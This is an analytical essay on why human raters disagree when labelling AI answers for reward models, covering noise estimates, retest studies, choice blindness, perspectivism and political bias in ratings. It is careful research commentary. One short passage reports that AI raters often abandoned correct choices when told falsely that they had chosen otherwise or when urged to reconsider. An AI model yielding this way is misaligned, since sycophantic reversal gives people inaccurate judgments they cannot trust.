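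In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the number of wrong labels directly. They used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that look implausible given the rest of the data. It flagged 39.0% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP, a data set built from Reddit votes, but only 3.6% in HelpSteer, an early Nvidia data set, and 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety data set that people and AI models labelled together.

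The high figures probably overstate how many labels are errors. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, exactly twice its 160,800 training pairs, which suggests that the program judged each answer separately. A rater who picks the better of two bad answers has made no mistake, but the label looks wrong when the chosen answer is judged alone. The program would also flag Daniel's labels in a data set labeled mostly by people like Ruth, because it detects labels that don't fit the rest, whether they come from mistakes or unpopular opinions.

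The claim that inconsistency is concentrated in close or ambiguous pairs has better support. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 HH-RLHF pairs 12 times each, then sorted the pairs by the difference between the scores an existing reward model gave the two responses. GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times on fewer than 40% of pairs in the fifth with the smallest differences, and on more than half in the fifth with the largest. Since the same model made all 12 judgments, differences in belief between raters can't explain the variation.

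Human labels show a weaker version of the same pattern. *PLC-DPO* (2026) describes a training method that estimates how likely each pair is to be a tie. On MultiPref, the estimate averaged 0.081 for pairs on which the human raters were unanimous, 0.090 for pairs on which they diverged and 0.100 for pairs that most of them called a tie. The order fits the error account, but the differences are small, so closeness evidently isn't the only thing that separates contested pairs from the others.

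### Asking the same person twice

A researcher can show raters the same pair again to separate slips from firm disagreement. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this with people who compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer drew on stored facts about the person and the other didn't. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

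The raters preferred the same answer as they had originally in 68.0% of cases. The figure was 73.9% when they had originally called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The researchers considered the slight preferences too unreliable to use for testing their reward model.

Raters repeated their own choices 68.0% of the time, which is lower than the rate at which two different OpenAI raters agreed. If people agree with themselves no more often than with other people, their disagreements don't reflect lasting differences between them. But the two rates come from different tasks, and with only 75 comparisons the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. A switch to "about the same" also seems to have counted as a failure to repeat the choice, so not every change was a reversal.

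A fair test would measure how well raters agree with each other and with themselves on the same material. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) comes close, although its raters judged how similar two answers were, not which was better. Agreement between raters was modest, at 0.373 for overall similarity and 0.329 for similarity of meaning, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet individual raters were highly consistent when they saw the same pair again after a substantial delay, with the two answers in reverse order. Slips alone can't explain why raters in this task disagreed with each other far more than with themselves.

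### Answering without an opinion

The more radical version of this account comes from research on opinion surveys. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 1964 finding by the political scientist Philip Converse that people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave answers that were barely related. Many apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, and researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the distribution of answers changes sharply when a survey adds an "I don't know" option. Nvidia's six-step scale has no neutral point, so raters who have no preference must invent one or declare the pair invalid.

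In 1995, the psychologist Paul Slovic described a less extreme but common case, in which people have relevant values but no ready-made ranking of the options. They construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever considerations come to mind. This explains why someone may choose A over B but score B higher when rating each separately, and why a "90% survival rate" attracts people who are put off by a "10% mortality rate".

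Take a third rater, Tom, who has never thought about immigration and wages. On Monday he notices the story of the single city and chooses answer A. On Thursday he notices the remark about economists and chooses B. He has a sensible reason each time, and he isn't careless. Averaging many such labels would show how often each consideration comes to mind, which may be worth knowing. If Tom were choosing between two identical greetings, the average would show nothing about his values.

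### Unstable scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such instability in PRISM, where people score AI answers on a scale up to 100, and in PluriHarms, where 100 people scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. They used a small language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers and measured how closely the lists matched, with 1 as the maximum. They then selected pairs of prompts that the same person had scored and that matched by at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody had scored the same prompt twice.

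They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by 15 points or more. By this measure 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. In 44 of the PRISM cases the person had scored exactly the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. The scores in these cases differed by 35 points on average. The researchers sorted the 44 cases by what they thought had gone wrong:

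| Interpretation | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement error | 4 | A model that merely repeats the user's message | 47, 1 |
| Real but unsettled opinion | 1 | A model that agrees with a remark about people who lead insurrections | 63, 85 |

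In PluriHarms, wording affected ratings. When the same person rated both prompts in one of three pairs that the researchers judged to mean the same thing, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in different words.

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined how inconsistent raters affect group verdicts. They measured each person's inconsistency, drew five raters at a time and took a majority vote on whether a prompt scored above 50 for harm. They report that filtering out the most inconsistent raters changed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, so inconsistent raters appear to be more lenient.

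### How well these findings hold up

The PRISM percentage doesn't measure how often people contradict themselves. PRISM lets a person send one message to several models and score each reply, and different replies deserve different scores. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers. An appendix gives a very different figure at the same matching threshold, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs, apparently from a much wider pool.

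The PluriHarms figure has a similar flaw. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers thought that in four of those pairs one prompt was more harmful than the other. In one pair, the first prompt describes children tormenting a cat and the second asks for days of abuse with injuries, so a rater who scores the second 20 points higher has understood the task. On the three pairs that were supposed to be equivalent, 29.2% of the double ratings differed by more than 15 points. That is still a lot, although only one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

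The 44 exact repeats are the most convincing evidence, because it is hard to defend scoring the same greeting 10, 50 and 100. But the researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, so they can't show how common inconsistency is. The researchers also sorted the cases themselves, partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content, which largely explains why they classed all 18 cases involving greetings and other small talk as non-attitudes. Several of the published examples include a score of exactly 50, which may just mean that someone left a slider in the middle. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, where Ghafouri and colleagues consider the problem most serious.

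The link between inconsistency and leniency may come partly from the measure of inconsistency, which is the variance of a person's scores within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, divided by the variance expected in random sets of that person's scores. Because of this division, someone who scores everything near 100 doesn't automatically look consistent. Their scores vary little both within themes and overall, so the ratio stays near 1.

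The ratio of a rater's score variance within a theme to their overall variance doesn't account for how strict the rater is. A strict rater who gives all harmful prompts 95 to 100 and all harmless ones 0 to 5 has a ratio close to 0, because her scores hardly vary within a harmful theme but vary widely overall. A more lenient rater might agree about the harmless prompts but spread the harmful ones evenly from 20 to 80 according to how bad each one is. If half the prompts are harmful, his ratio is about 0.4, so he looks much less consistent than she does, even if both would repeat every score exactly a week later. Making distinctions within a theme raises the ratio, and strict raters have less room to make them near the top of the scale.

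The headline effects also need correcting. The 13.2 points are the gap between the more consistent half of raters and the less consistent half, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much. According to an appendix, 17 verdicts changed when only the consistent raters were kept, and 11 changed when only the inconsistent ones were kept. PluriHarms has about 150 prompts, so the 18.6% figure appears to combine both counts, and removing the inconsistent raters alone changed about 11% of verdicts. Some of those changes would probably have happened after removing any half of the raters, because a panel of five can easily reach either verdict on a borderline prompt.

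Most raters in PluriHarms gave scores that varied less within themes than random sets of their own scores would, so their ratings evidently contain a good deal of structure. The study shows that some people give very different scores to the same thing, but it doesn't show how many labels are like that, especially when raters compare two answers side by side instead of scoring one at a time.

### Swapping the answer after the choice

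Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested preference labels with a method from psychology. In the original experiments, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many confidently explained a choice they had never made. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

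For the AI version, 50 people each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After half of these choices, a new page showed only the answer they had chosen and asked why it was better. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead. Participants failed to point out 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 pointed out none. One participant had chosen an answer that connected the name Lucifer with Venus as the morning star. The same person praised the "specific and accurate information" in the rejected answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, when the page showed it instead.

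The 91% is not an error rate for preference labels, because participants had already made their choices when the swap took place. Someone can forget which of two unfamiliar texts they picked and still pick the same one again. Some participants may also have noticed the swap and kept quiet. AI models coded the explanations and counted a swap as noticed only if the participant explicitly mentioned it, yet 40% of participants showed some sign of awareness, including in a questionnaire at the end. The experiment does undermine the practice of asking raters to explain their labels. If people can justify an answer they rejected, Ruth's written reasons are weak evidence of why she chose A.

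In the same study, participants' choices matched the original HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, barely better than chance and lower than the 63% that Anthropic had found. This low agreement shows that the labels depend little on a preference everyone shares. But different people made the two sets of choices, so it doesn't show whether either group was unsure.

AI raters had a similar problem. Wu told fifteen older models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false claim in 4% to 33% of cases. But when Wu instead described their choice correctly and urged them to reconsider, the typical model gave in 91% of the time.

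Wu also flipped some of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained two small reward models on them. Flipping 10% of labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy on untouched test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. The average reward gap was more sensitive, halving when 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. The calculation with f predicts roughly this pattern, since random flips shrink gaps long before they reverse them. A developer who checks only accuracy could therefore miss a serious loss of information. With 30% of labels flipped, the smaller model's scores also tracked answer length more closely than before, so random error can strengthen an existing bias.

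Which labels were wrong mattered more than how many. Flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps reversed 40% of the smaller model's preferences on the test pairs, almost as many as flipping half of all labels at random. Flipping the 30% with the largest gaps reversed 23%. Wu takes this as a warning because people are least sure about close pairs. But the experiment flipped every close pair, while an undecided rater would get only about half of them "wrong". Indecision should therefore do less harm, but a bias that pushed most raters the same way on close pairs could do just as much.

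### Reversals and the role of belief

If most disagreement is error or unsettled opinion, raters who see a pair again should change their answers about as often as two different raters would disagree over it. These changes should be most common on close pairs and on questions the raters have never considered. Adding a "no preference" option should remove many of the unstable labels, and the remaining labels should be easier to reproduce. If raters form their preferences on the spot, rewording a prompt without changing its meaning should also change many labels.

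If most disagreement is error or unsettled opinion, raters' beliefs should explain little of it. Once a researcher knows how other people judged a pair, learning a rater's opinion of immigration shouldn't much improve a guess about her label. Ghafouri and colleagues found that politics, religion and other traits barely predicted how inconsistent a person was, but this doesn't show that beliefs have little effect on labels, because two people can be equally consistent and still disagree every time.

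Frequent reversals on a retest wouldn't rule out confirmation bias either. Given two equally good answers, a rater with the average political bias in the experiments that Ditto and colleagues combined would choose the one that fits her politics about 64% of the time. If she decided afresh on the retest, she would repeat her choice on only 54% of pairs. Her labels would look almost random when compared with her first ones, but across hundreds of pairs they would still favour her politics.

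## The case that raters disagree for good reasons

Raters may also disagree because they want different things from an answer, without any mistake or bias on either side. In one pair from MultiPref, someone asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer is a 356-word numbered list of considerations, and the other is a 53-word reply that it depends on the person. Raters will prefer the longer answer if they want help deciding and the shorter one if they want a quick reply.

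Researchers who study language data often call this view perspectivism. Its proponents argue that developers should record raters' disagreements instead of averaging them away. Most of their evidence comes from older labelling tasks, such as spotting hate speech.

### More than one fair reading

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, made an early case that raters disagree for good reasons, using medical sentences. Workers read a sentence with two highlighted terms and chose the relation it expressed, such as "treats" or "causes". When a sentence described antibiotics as the first-line treatment for typhus, everyone chose "treats". Workers disagreed about another sentence, which reported that people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were in short supply during the Second World War. A reader can infer from the shortage that antibiotics treat typhus, but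 the sentence doesn't state it.

Aroyo and Welty concluded that disagreement between raters is "not noise but signal", because they could tell from it that a sentence was vague. They also found that more detailed guidelines removed disagreement by forcing people into choices they might not believe in, without improving the labels.

Aroyo and Welty also claimed that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative", but one of their own findings makes this hard to accept. Medical experts marked haemophilia as the cause of a joint disease in a sentence that mentioned only a "relationship" between the two. The experts knew that haemophilia causes the disease, while lay workers read the sentence more literally and marked nothing. Aroyo and Welty count this against the experts, which makes sense only if there is a fact about what the sentence states. The experts' belief also clearly shaped their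 reading, even though the belief was true.

Their method doesn't protect every dissenter either. It classes workers as low quality if they consistently disagree with the crowd and generally agree with nobody else, even if they are well informed.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, is more cautious. Plank defines human label variation as plausible differences between labels, which excludes slips of attention, and avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that two views can't both hold. For example, when one person asks "Everything ok?" and the other replies "I'm just mad at my agent", raters could fairly take the reply as a yes or a no. Plank acknowledges that separating errors from real variation remains an open problem, so the definition doesn't give developers a way to sort actual labels.

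### Who loses a majority vote

Majority voting can discard the judgments of people with relevant experience. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) cites a study of tweets about gangs in which experts from the communities concerned drew on their own experience and labelled the tweets differently from graduate students. Few raters on an ordinary crowdwork platform would have such experience, so they would be outvoted. Voting can also make labels inconsistent even if every rater is consistent. If most of one panel finds a phrase offensive and most of another doesn't, two posts containing the phrase get opposite labels.

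Davani and colleagues trained a model to predict each rater's labels separately, using 18 people's judgments of hate speech and 82 people's judgments of six emotions. They then took a majority vote of the predictions. This did at least as well as training on the majority label on all seven tasks.

The result suggests that individual raters have stable patterns that a model can learn. But it doesn't show that the minority was right, because Davani and colleagues were still trying to predict the majority's label. A model can learn to predict a rater who flags whatever offends her politics as easily as one with rare expertise.

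Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data labelling in *The Consensus Trap*. They argue that workers in insecure jobs often give the label they think the client wants, because an honest one might cost them money. If so, agreement rates make raters' views look more alike than they are.

### Correct answers and reasonable answers

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct AI answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people from all backgrounds would agree with it. It is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths" of the population would agree with it. The question about South Africa's president has a correct answer, while Ruth's and Daniel's favourite answers on immigration and wages could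 both be reasonable.

Sorensen and colleagues object that training on average preferences treats differences between people as noise. They describe three alternatives. A model could present the whole range of reasonable answers, so Ruth and Daniel would each see their own view and the other's. It could adopt a particular perspective on request, or it could give each answer as often as some chosen population would.

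Sorensen and colleagues define "reasonable" partly by how many people agree, so a popular misconception could qualify, and confirmation bias is one way misconceptions survive. They allow developers to add restrictions, for example on safety, and warn that a badly drawn range could create false balance. But developers then have to decide which popular views to leave out, and they can't settle that using preference labels.

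*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on reward models, also reports that even trained raters struggled with some pairs, and concludes that some preferences are "inherently ill-defined or non-universal". Preferences that are clear but not universal fit the view that raters disagree for good reasons, while ill-defined ones fit the view that raters have no settled opinion.

### Ten causes of disagreement

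The most direct evidence about preference labels comes from *Diverging Preferences*, which examined two datasets, MultiPref and Nvidia's HelpSteer2. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), each pair had four raters, two of them experts with a graduate degree in a relevant subject and two ordinary crowdworkers. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Its raters scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the difference between the scores.

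A pair of answers counted as "diverging" if raters preferred different answers and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Each answer had at least one rater who strongly preferred it in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

The researchers worked out a list of ten causes from 100 diverging pairs in each data set. Three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each to see whether they agreed on the causes. They report these frequencies:

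| Cause | What raters disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Task underspecification | What the prompt was asking for | 20% | 22% |
| Refuse vs. refuse | Which way of declining is better | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | Whether the content is acceptable | 16% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in the AI answers | 14% | 24% |
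| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of writing is more pleasing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Comply vs. refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model can do the task | 4% | 4% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because a pair can have several causes. Agreement between the three coders, corrected for chance, was moderate, at 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as a match. With partial credit for overlapping sets, it was 0.68 and 0.62. The samples were also small. In a sample of 100 pairs, a share of 20% could easily be eight points too high or too low.

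*Diverging Preferences* concludes that most disagreements come from "individual predilections" rather than raters' errors. The table can't establish this, because it has no category for raters' errors. The "errors" it lists are mistakes in the AI answers. If a rater clicks the wrong answer by mistake and one answer is longer, a coder may well attribute the disagreement to verbosity. The researchers also coded only diverging pairs, so it is unclear whether length differences were more common in those pairs than in pairs on which everyone agreed.

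Mistakes alone could also produce a figure like 39%. Suppose all raters share the same preferences but each picks the wrong answer 16% of the time, the error rate that could account for OpenAI's agreement figures. Four such raters would fail to be unanimous on half of all pairs. The pairs where raters strongly prefer opposite responses are harder to explain as mistakes, and they are the best evidence here that raters want different things.

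### How much room the table leaves for belief

Belief-driven reading could not appear in the table either, because the ten causes describe differences between two answers or what the prompt leaves open, while belief-driven reading depends on the rater. The researchers describe raters' fluency in English, their education for MultiPref and their residence in the United States for HelpSteer2, but not their beliefs. If Ruth and Daniel had rated a pair in either data set, a coder might have attributed their disagreement to the vague question or a difference in length.

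The table still gives a rough idea of how much of the disagreement raters' beliefs could explain. Beliefs could matter most in disagreements about safety, refusals and errors. One MultiPref prompt asks why Latinos are privileged. One answer says that Latinos, like everyone, can experience both privilege and oppression, while the other apologises and denies that they are privileged. A rater's opinions about race would very likely affect that choice. In another pair, the user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer rejects the idea, while the other suggests some methods. A rater who holds a false belief may also see a mistake in an accurate answer.

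In MultiPref, safety, errors and the two comparisons involving refusals account for between 20% and 55% of the pairs on which raters disagreed. The share is 55% if no pair had more than one of these causes, and 20% if the causes overlapped as much as possible. The same calculation for HelpSteer2 gives between 24% and 28%, nearly all of it from errors. (This leaves out disagreements about capabilities, where the published example is an oddly spelled sum.) As a share of all pairs, the upper limits are about 21% for MultiPref and 7% for HelpSteer2.

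These limits are probably too high in one respect, because many such disagreements can arise without confirmation bias. Two raters with the same politics can differ over how stern a refusal should be. But the limits could also be too low, because disagreements that stem from belief may be classed as something else. Someone who dislikes an answer's conclusion may find the answer long-winded, and Ruth and Daniel's different ideas of whose wages the user meant would count as task underspecification. Still, confirmation bias can't be the main cause of disagreement in HelpSteer2 unless many of the disagreements about length and layout are really about belief.

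The large difference between the two data sets comes mostly from their prompts. More than 95% of the prompts in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) came from ShareGPT, a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations. HelpSteer2's raters also had instructions to flag unsafe content. MultiPref, by contrast, includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. A developer who adds thousands of prompts about race or crime should therefore expect raters' beliefs to affect the ratings more, even if the raters stay the same.

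### When beliefs decide what counts as offensive

Perspective and bias are hardest to separate when people judge offensive language. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 short posts were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five used African American English without such prejudice, and five contained swear words that didn't refer to any group. Participants then answered questions about their attitudes, including some that measured what the researchers call racist beliefs (denial of racial inequality or resentment of minorities).

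People who scored higher on racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less racist (correlation −0.57). Those who thought hate speech does harm rated the posts as more racist (0.53), and conservatives rated them as less racist than liberals did (−0.44). Black and white participants did not differ significantly on this question, so beliefs predicted the ratings better than race did. People who scored higher on racist beliefs also rated posts in African American English as slightly more racist (0.09), so they weren't simply more lenient raters.

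A second study was closer to ordinary labelling, with 173 raters, 571 posts and six ratings per post. Raters with more racist beliefs again tended to give anti-Black posts lower ratings, and conservative raters tended to rate posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist.

Some beliefs may help people notice harm. In one post, the writer admits to disliking Black doctors and calls it just a preference. A rater who has heard people excuse discrimination this way will recognise the excuse, while a rater who thinks racial inequality is in the past may believe it is just a preference. If so, a pool with too few raters of the first kind will miss real harm, as with the gang tweets.

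The other interpretation is that beliefs distort how people read the posts. One post in African American English advises cutting people off to make room for someone who will benefit from you. A rater who calls that racist is probably reacting to the dialect rather than the advice. In principle, people who worry about hate speech could also see racism in innocent remarks. Sap and colleagues found no significant sign of this in posts that contained only dialect or swearing, but the first study had only ten such posts.

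The correlations fit both interpretations. Sap and colleagues use the word "bias" both for any skew in ratings and for harmful errors such as treating a dialect as toxic. The attitude questions also overlap with the rating task, since someone who resents minorities is unlikely to object to a post that expresses the same resentment. Because participants rated the posts first, the posts may also have influenced their answers about attitudes.

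It would help to ask raters what a post states separately from how bad it is. If two raters disagree about whether the writer expressed a preference about doctors' race, at least one has misread the post. If they agree on that but not on whether the post is racist, they differ over values or over what the remark implies, and a developer has to decide whose judgment to use. Sap and colleagues leave that question open, but their results suggest that existing software may already favour one side. For anti-Black posts, scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, correlated more closely with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people low in them (0.17), although the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

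### Reasons a rater would stand by

If raters disagree for good reasons, their differences should persist when they see the same pair of responses again. They should be able to explain their choices and still endorse them after hearing the other side. Clearer instructions should reduce disagreement about the task but not about taste.

In HelpSteer2, agreement on how helpful an answer was rose from 0.47 to 0.71 after Wang, Dong and colleagues and their contractor clarified the guidelines and made other changes. Clearer instructions may explain some of the rise, but they also removed raters who often disagreed with the others and kept only the three closest ratings of each answer, which would raise agreement even if nobody had understood the task any better.

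There is better evidence for lasting differences between individuals. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, cites several that found stable individual patterns and one that found moral values affected judgments of offensiveness more than geography or culture did. On less socially charged tasks, such as judging whether two words are similar, demographic traits don't consistently explain people's labels. A developer who wants to know which raters like short answers should therefore look at their past choices rather than their age or gender.

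*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical check on whether the labels for a task fit one shared truth or a separate truth for each person. But people with stable biases could also appear to have separate truths, so a stable difference between raters isn't necessarily legitimate.

Raters' explanations are weak evidence too, as the experiment with swapped answers showed. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) therefore inferred raters' rules from their labels, using 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each judged for safety. Some raters marked a harmless reply as unsafe because the user had written something harmful, although their task was to judge only the reply. Oesterling and colleagues class this as a misunderstanding. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed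 the subject instead of refusing, which the researchers class as a defensible reading of an unclear policy.

Researchers tested inferred rules on AI raters by editing out the features of a text that a rule depended on and checking whether the verdict changed, which it often did. The same test on people would show whether the reason a rater gives affects the label.

Asking whether raters endorse their choices separates taste from bias only if they also consider the rule behind those choices. A rater who likes short answers can notice this preference and be content for it to affect her labels. Ruth would also stand by her label and could give sensible reasons for it, but she would be less likely to endorse the habit of checking claims more carefully when she disagrees with them.

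## Do raters' own beliefs predict how they rate AI answers?

Few data sets record both what raters believe and which AI answers they prefer. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that PRISM does not record participants' positions on political issues and that the data set from *Cultivating Pluralism* has no political prompts. Their own data set, PARETO, provides the most direct evidence so far. On divisive political questions, people's positions strongly predicted which AI answers they approved of. It is less clear whether their positions also made them misjudge the answers.

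### Two sides rate the same answers

Stray and colleagues chose 20 issues that divide Americans, such as abortion, gun control and school vouchers. For each issue they took ten questions from Reddit, ranging from neutral to strongly worded on either side. Five AI models answered every question in their usual way. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, also wrote one answer arguing for the policy, one arguing against it, and a balanced one with a short paragraph for each side. All the answers were about 150 words long and unformatted, so length and layout, two of the most common causes of disagreement in *Diverging Preferences*, can explain little of how people rated them.

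Each of the 7,434 American participants covered four issues. For each issue they stated their own position, read one answer without knowing which model had written it, and rated how far they agreed with seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response". This produced 208,152 ratings. The researchers converted the five-step scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", into scores from 0 to 1, and classed one position on each issue as conservative and the other as liberal. The average approval scores for GPT-5.4's answers were:

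| | Raters on the conservative side | Raters on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative answer | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal answer | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced answer | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Both groups generally approved of answers that argued for their own position and were close to neutral about answers that argued against it. The difference, 0.27 in each group, is slightly more than one step on the scale. It can't be due to GPT-5.4 arguing better for one side, because then both groups would have preferred the same answers.

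This gap is larger than the average bias in the psychology experiments that Ditto and colleagues combined, which was about half a standard deviation. Scores must lie between 0 and 1, which limits their standard deviation, so a gap of 0.27 between these averages must be at least 0.57 standard deviations. If the true standard deviation is 0.3, a plausible value for a five-step scale, the gap is 0.9 standard deviations. By the same rough conversion as before, a rater choosing between a liberal and a conservative answer would then pick the one on their own side about 74% of the time. Even so, a person's side would account for only about a sixth of the variation in ratings of a one-sided answer.

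Age, sex, ethnicity and employment made almost no difference to approval once the researchers controlled for a person's position and the type of answer. OpenAI's survey of its InstructGPT contractors asked about such traits but not about opinions, so it would probably have missed this pattern. A general political label isn't a good substitute for a person's position either, because most participants took the liberal side on some of their four issues and the conservative side on others.

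### Approval and fairness

Each side rated balanced answers only about 0.06 lower than answers that argued for its own position, but the gap was much larger on some issues. People who wanted abortion to be illegal in all or most cases gave balanced answers 26% less approval than answers on their own side, and supporters of moving police funds to social services gave them 14% less. Because both sides had equal space, Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people objecting to the other side appearing in the answer at all. One participant rejected a balanced answer on school vouchers because there were "not two sides of this coin". That person may have understood the answer but thought that a chatbot shouldn't present the opposing view.

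The fairness ratings are more suggestive of biased reading. The researchers told GPT-5.4 to write its one-sided answers as plain statements of fact, without attributing the arguments to supporters. People on the favoured side still rated these answers about as fair as the balanced ones, with an average difference of 2% or less. A reader with no stake in the issue would presumably find the balanced answer fairer. But "fair" can also mean "reasonable", and participants saw only one answer per issue, so they never compared the two kinds directly. They also seem to have given some credit for balance, because the balanced answers trailed the one-sided ones by less on fairness than on approval.

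Ratings of approval, fairness, bias against the rater's view and the other qualities all correlated with one another, mostly strongly. Stray and colleagues conclude that the questions measure a single thing, which they call ideologically motivated approval. If so, developers gain less than they expect from asking raters to score truthfulness and helpfulness separately, because a rater who likes the conclusion may give both higher scores. But the correlations alone don't establish bias, because a good answer deserves high marks on several questions, and people who fill in a grid of ratings on one screen tend to repeat the same scores.

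Participants also explained what they had liked or disliked, and an AI model sorted their comments. Among people who liked a one-sided answer, 26% praised its accuracy, compared with 13% of those who liked a balanced answer. Among people who disliked a one-sided answer, 60% complained that it was one-sided, but only 4% that it contained false statements. This resembles the football film, where the two groups noticed different faults. The comparison is loose because the AI model tagged only praise in comments from people who had liked an answer, so it would have missed any complaint from them that the answer was one-sided. It also found praise for a respectful, neutral tone in 78% of the favourable comments on one-sided answers, which seems implausibly high when the minimum comment length was only 60 characters.

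### A slant that both parties see

People with opposed politics can still agree on how to describe a text. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had Americans compare anonymous answers from different AI models head to head, and asked which way the answers leaned politically, not whether participants approved of them. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 people, covering 24 models and 30 topics.

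Republicans and Democrats largely agreed on which way the models' answers leaned. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both groups perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, and Republicans perceived a stronger slant. One answer, from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, so readers can see which side it takes whatever their own view.

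Beliefs may still have affected how strong the slant seemed. Psychologists have often found that people with firm views see even-handed news coverage as biased against their side, a pattern called the hostile media effect. This could explain why Republicans saw a larger slant than Democrats, but not why Democrats saw a slant in their own favour.

Describing an answer and judging its merit are therefore different tasks, and raters' politics seem to matter less when they describe it. A developer could ask raters which side an answer favours or which objections it leaves out, as well as which answer they prefer, because neither kind of rating can replace the other. Participants in Westwood and his colleagues' study rated models from xAI, Elon Musk's company, as the second most left-leaning. In PARETO, both sides approved of a newer xAI model, Grok 4.1, almost equally (0.60 and 0.61), but its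 answers were less popular than the balanced ones.

Agreement between the parties doesn't show that they are right, especially about facts. Hall told Harrison that a factually correct answer may not seem neutral, and that he and his colleagues planned to test questions where the facts are clear.

### Politics and factual claims

The closest evidence on factual questions comes from people judging news, not AI answers. Martel, Allen and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,380 Americans for *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation*. They recorded participants' politics, then showed them 80 headlines. Twenty were about entertainment. The other 60 included equal numbers of true and false headlines, and equal numbers favouring Democrats and Republicans. Participants could flag any headline they thought was false or misleading, but had to explain each flag.

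Whether a political headline was true affected flagging much more than which party it favoured. The odds that a participant flagged a headline were nearly five times as high if it was false as if it was true, but only about 25% higher if it favoured the other party instead of their own. However, the false headlines came from the fact-checking site Snopes, and some may have been easy to spot. Two answers from a modern AI model are usually closer in accuracy, so raters' politics could have more influence on which one they prefer.

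Martel and colleagues also measured how politically motivated each participant was, combining hostility to the other party, strength of views and political knowledge. The more motivated half were more biased in what they flagged, but also more accurate. They placed 77% of their flags on false headlines, compared with 62% for the less motivated half. The pattern was similar when the researchers analysed hostility and strength of views separately, which suggests that knowledge was not the only reason for it. A developer who hired only people without strong political views might therefore reduce both bias and accuracy.

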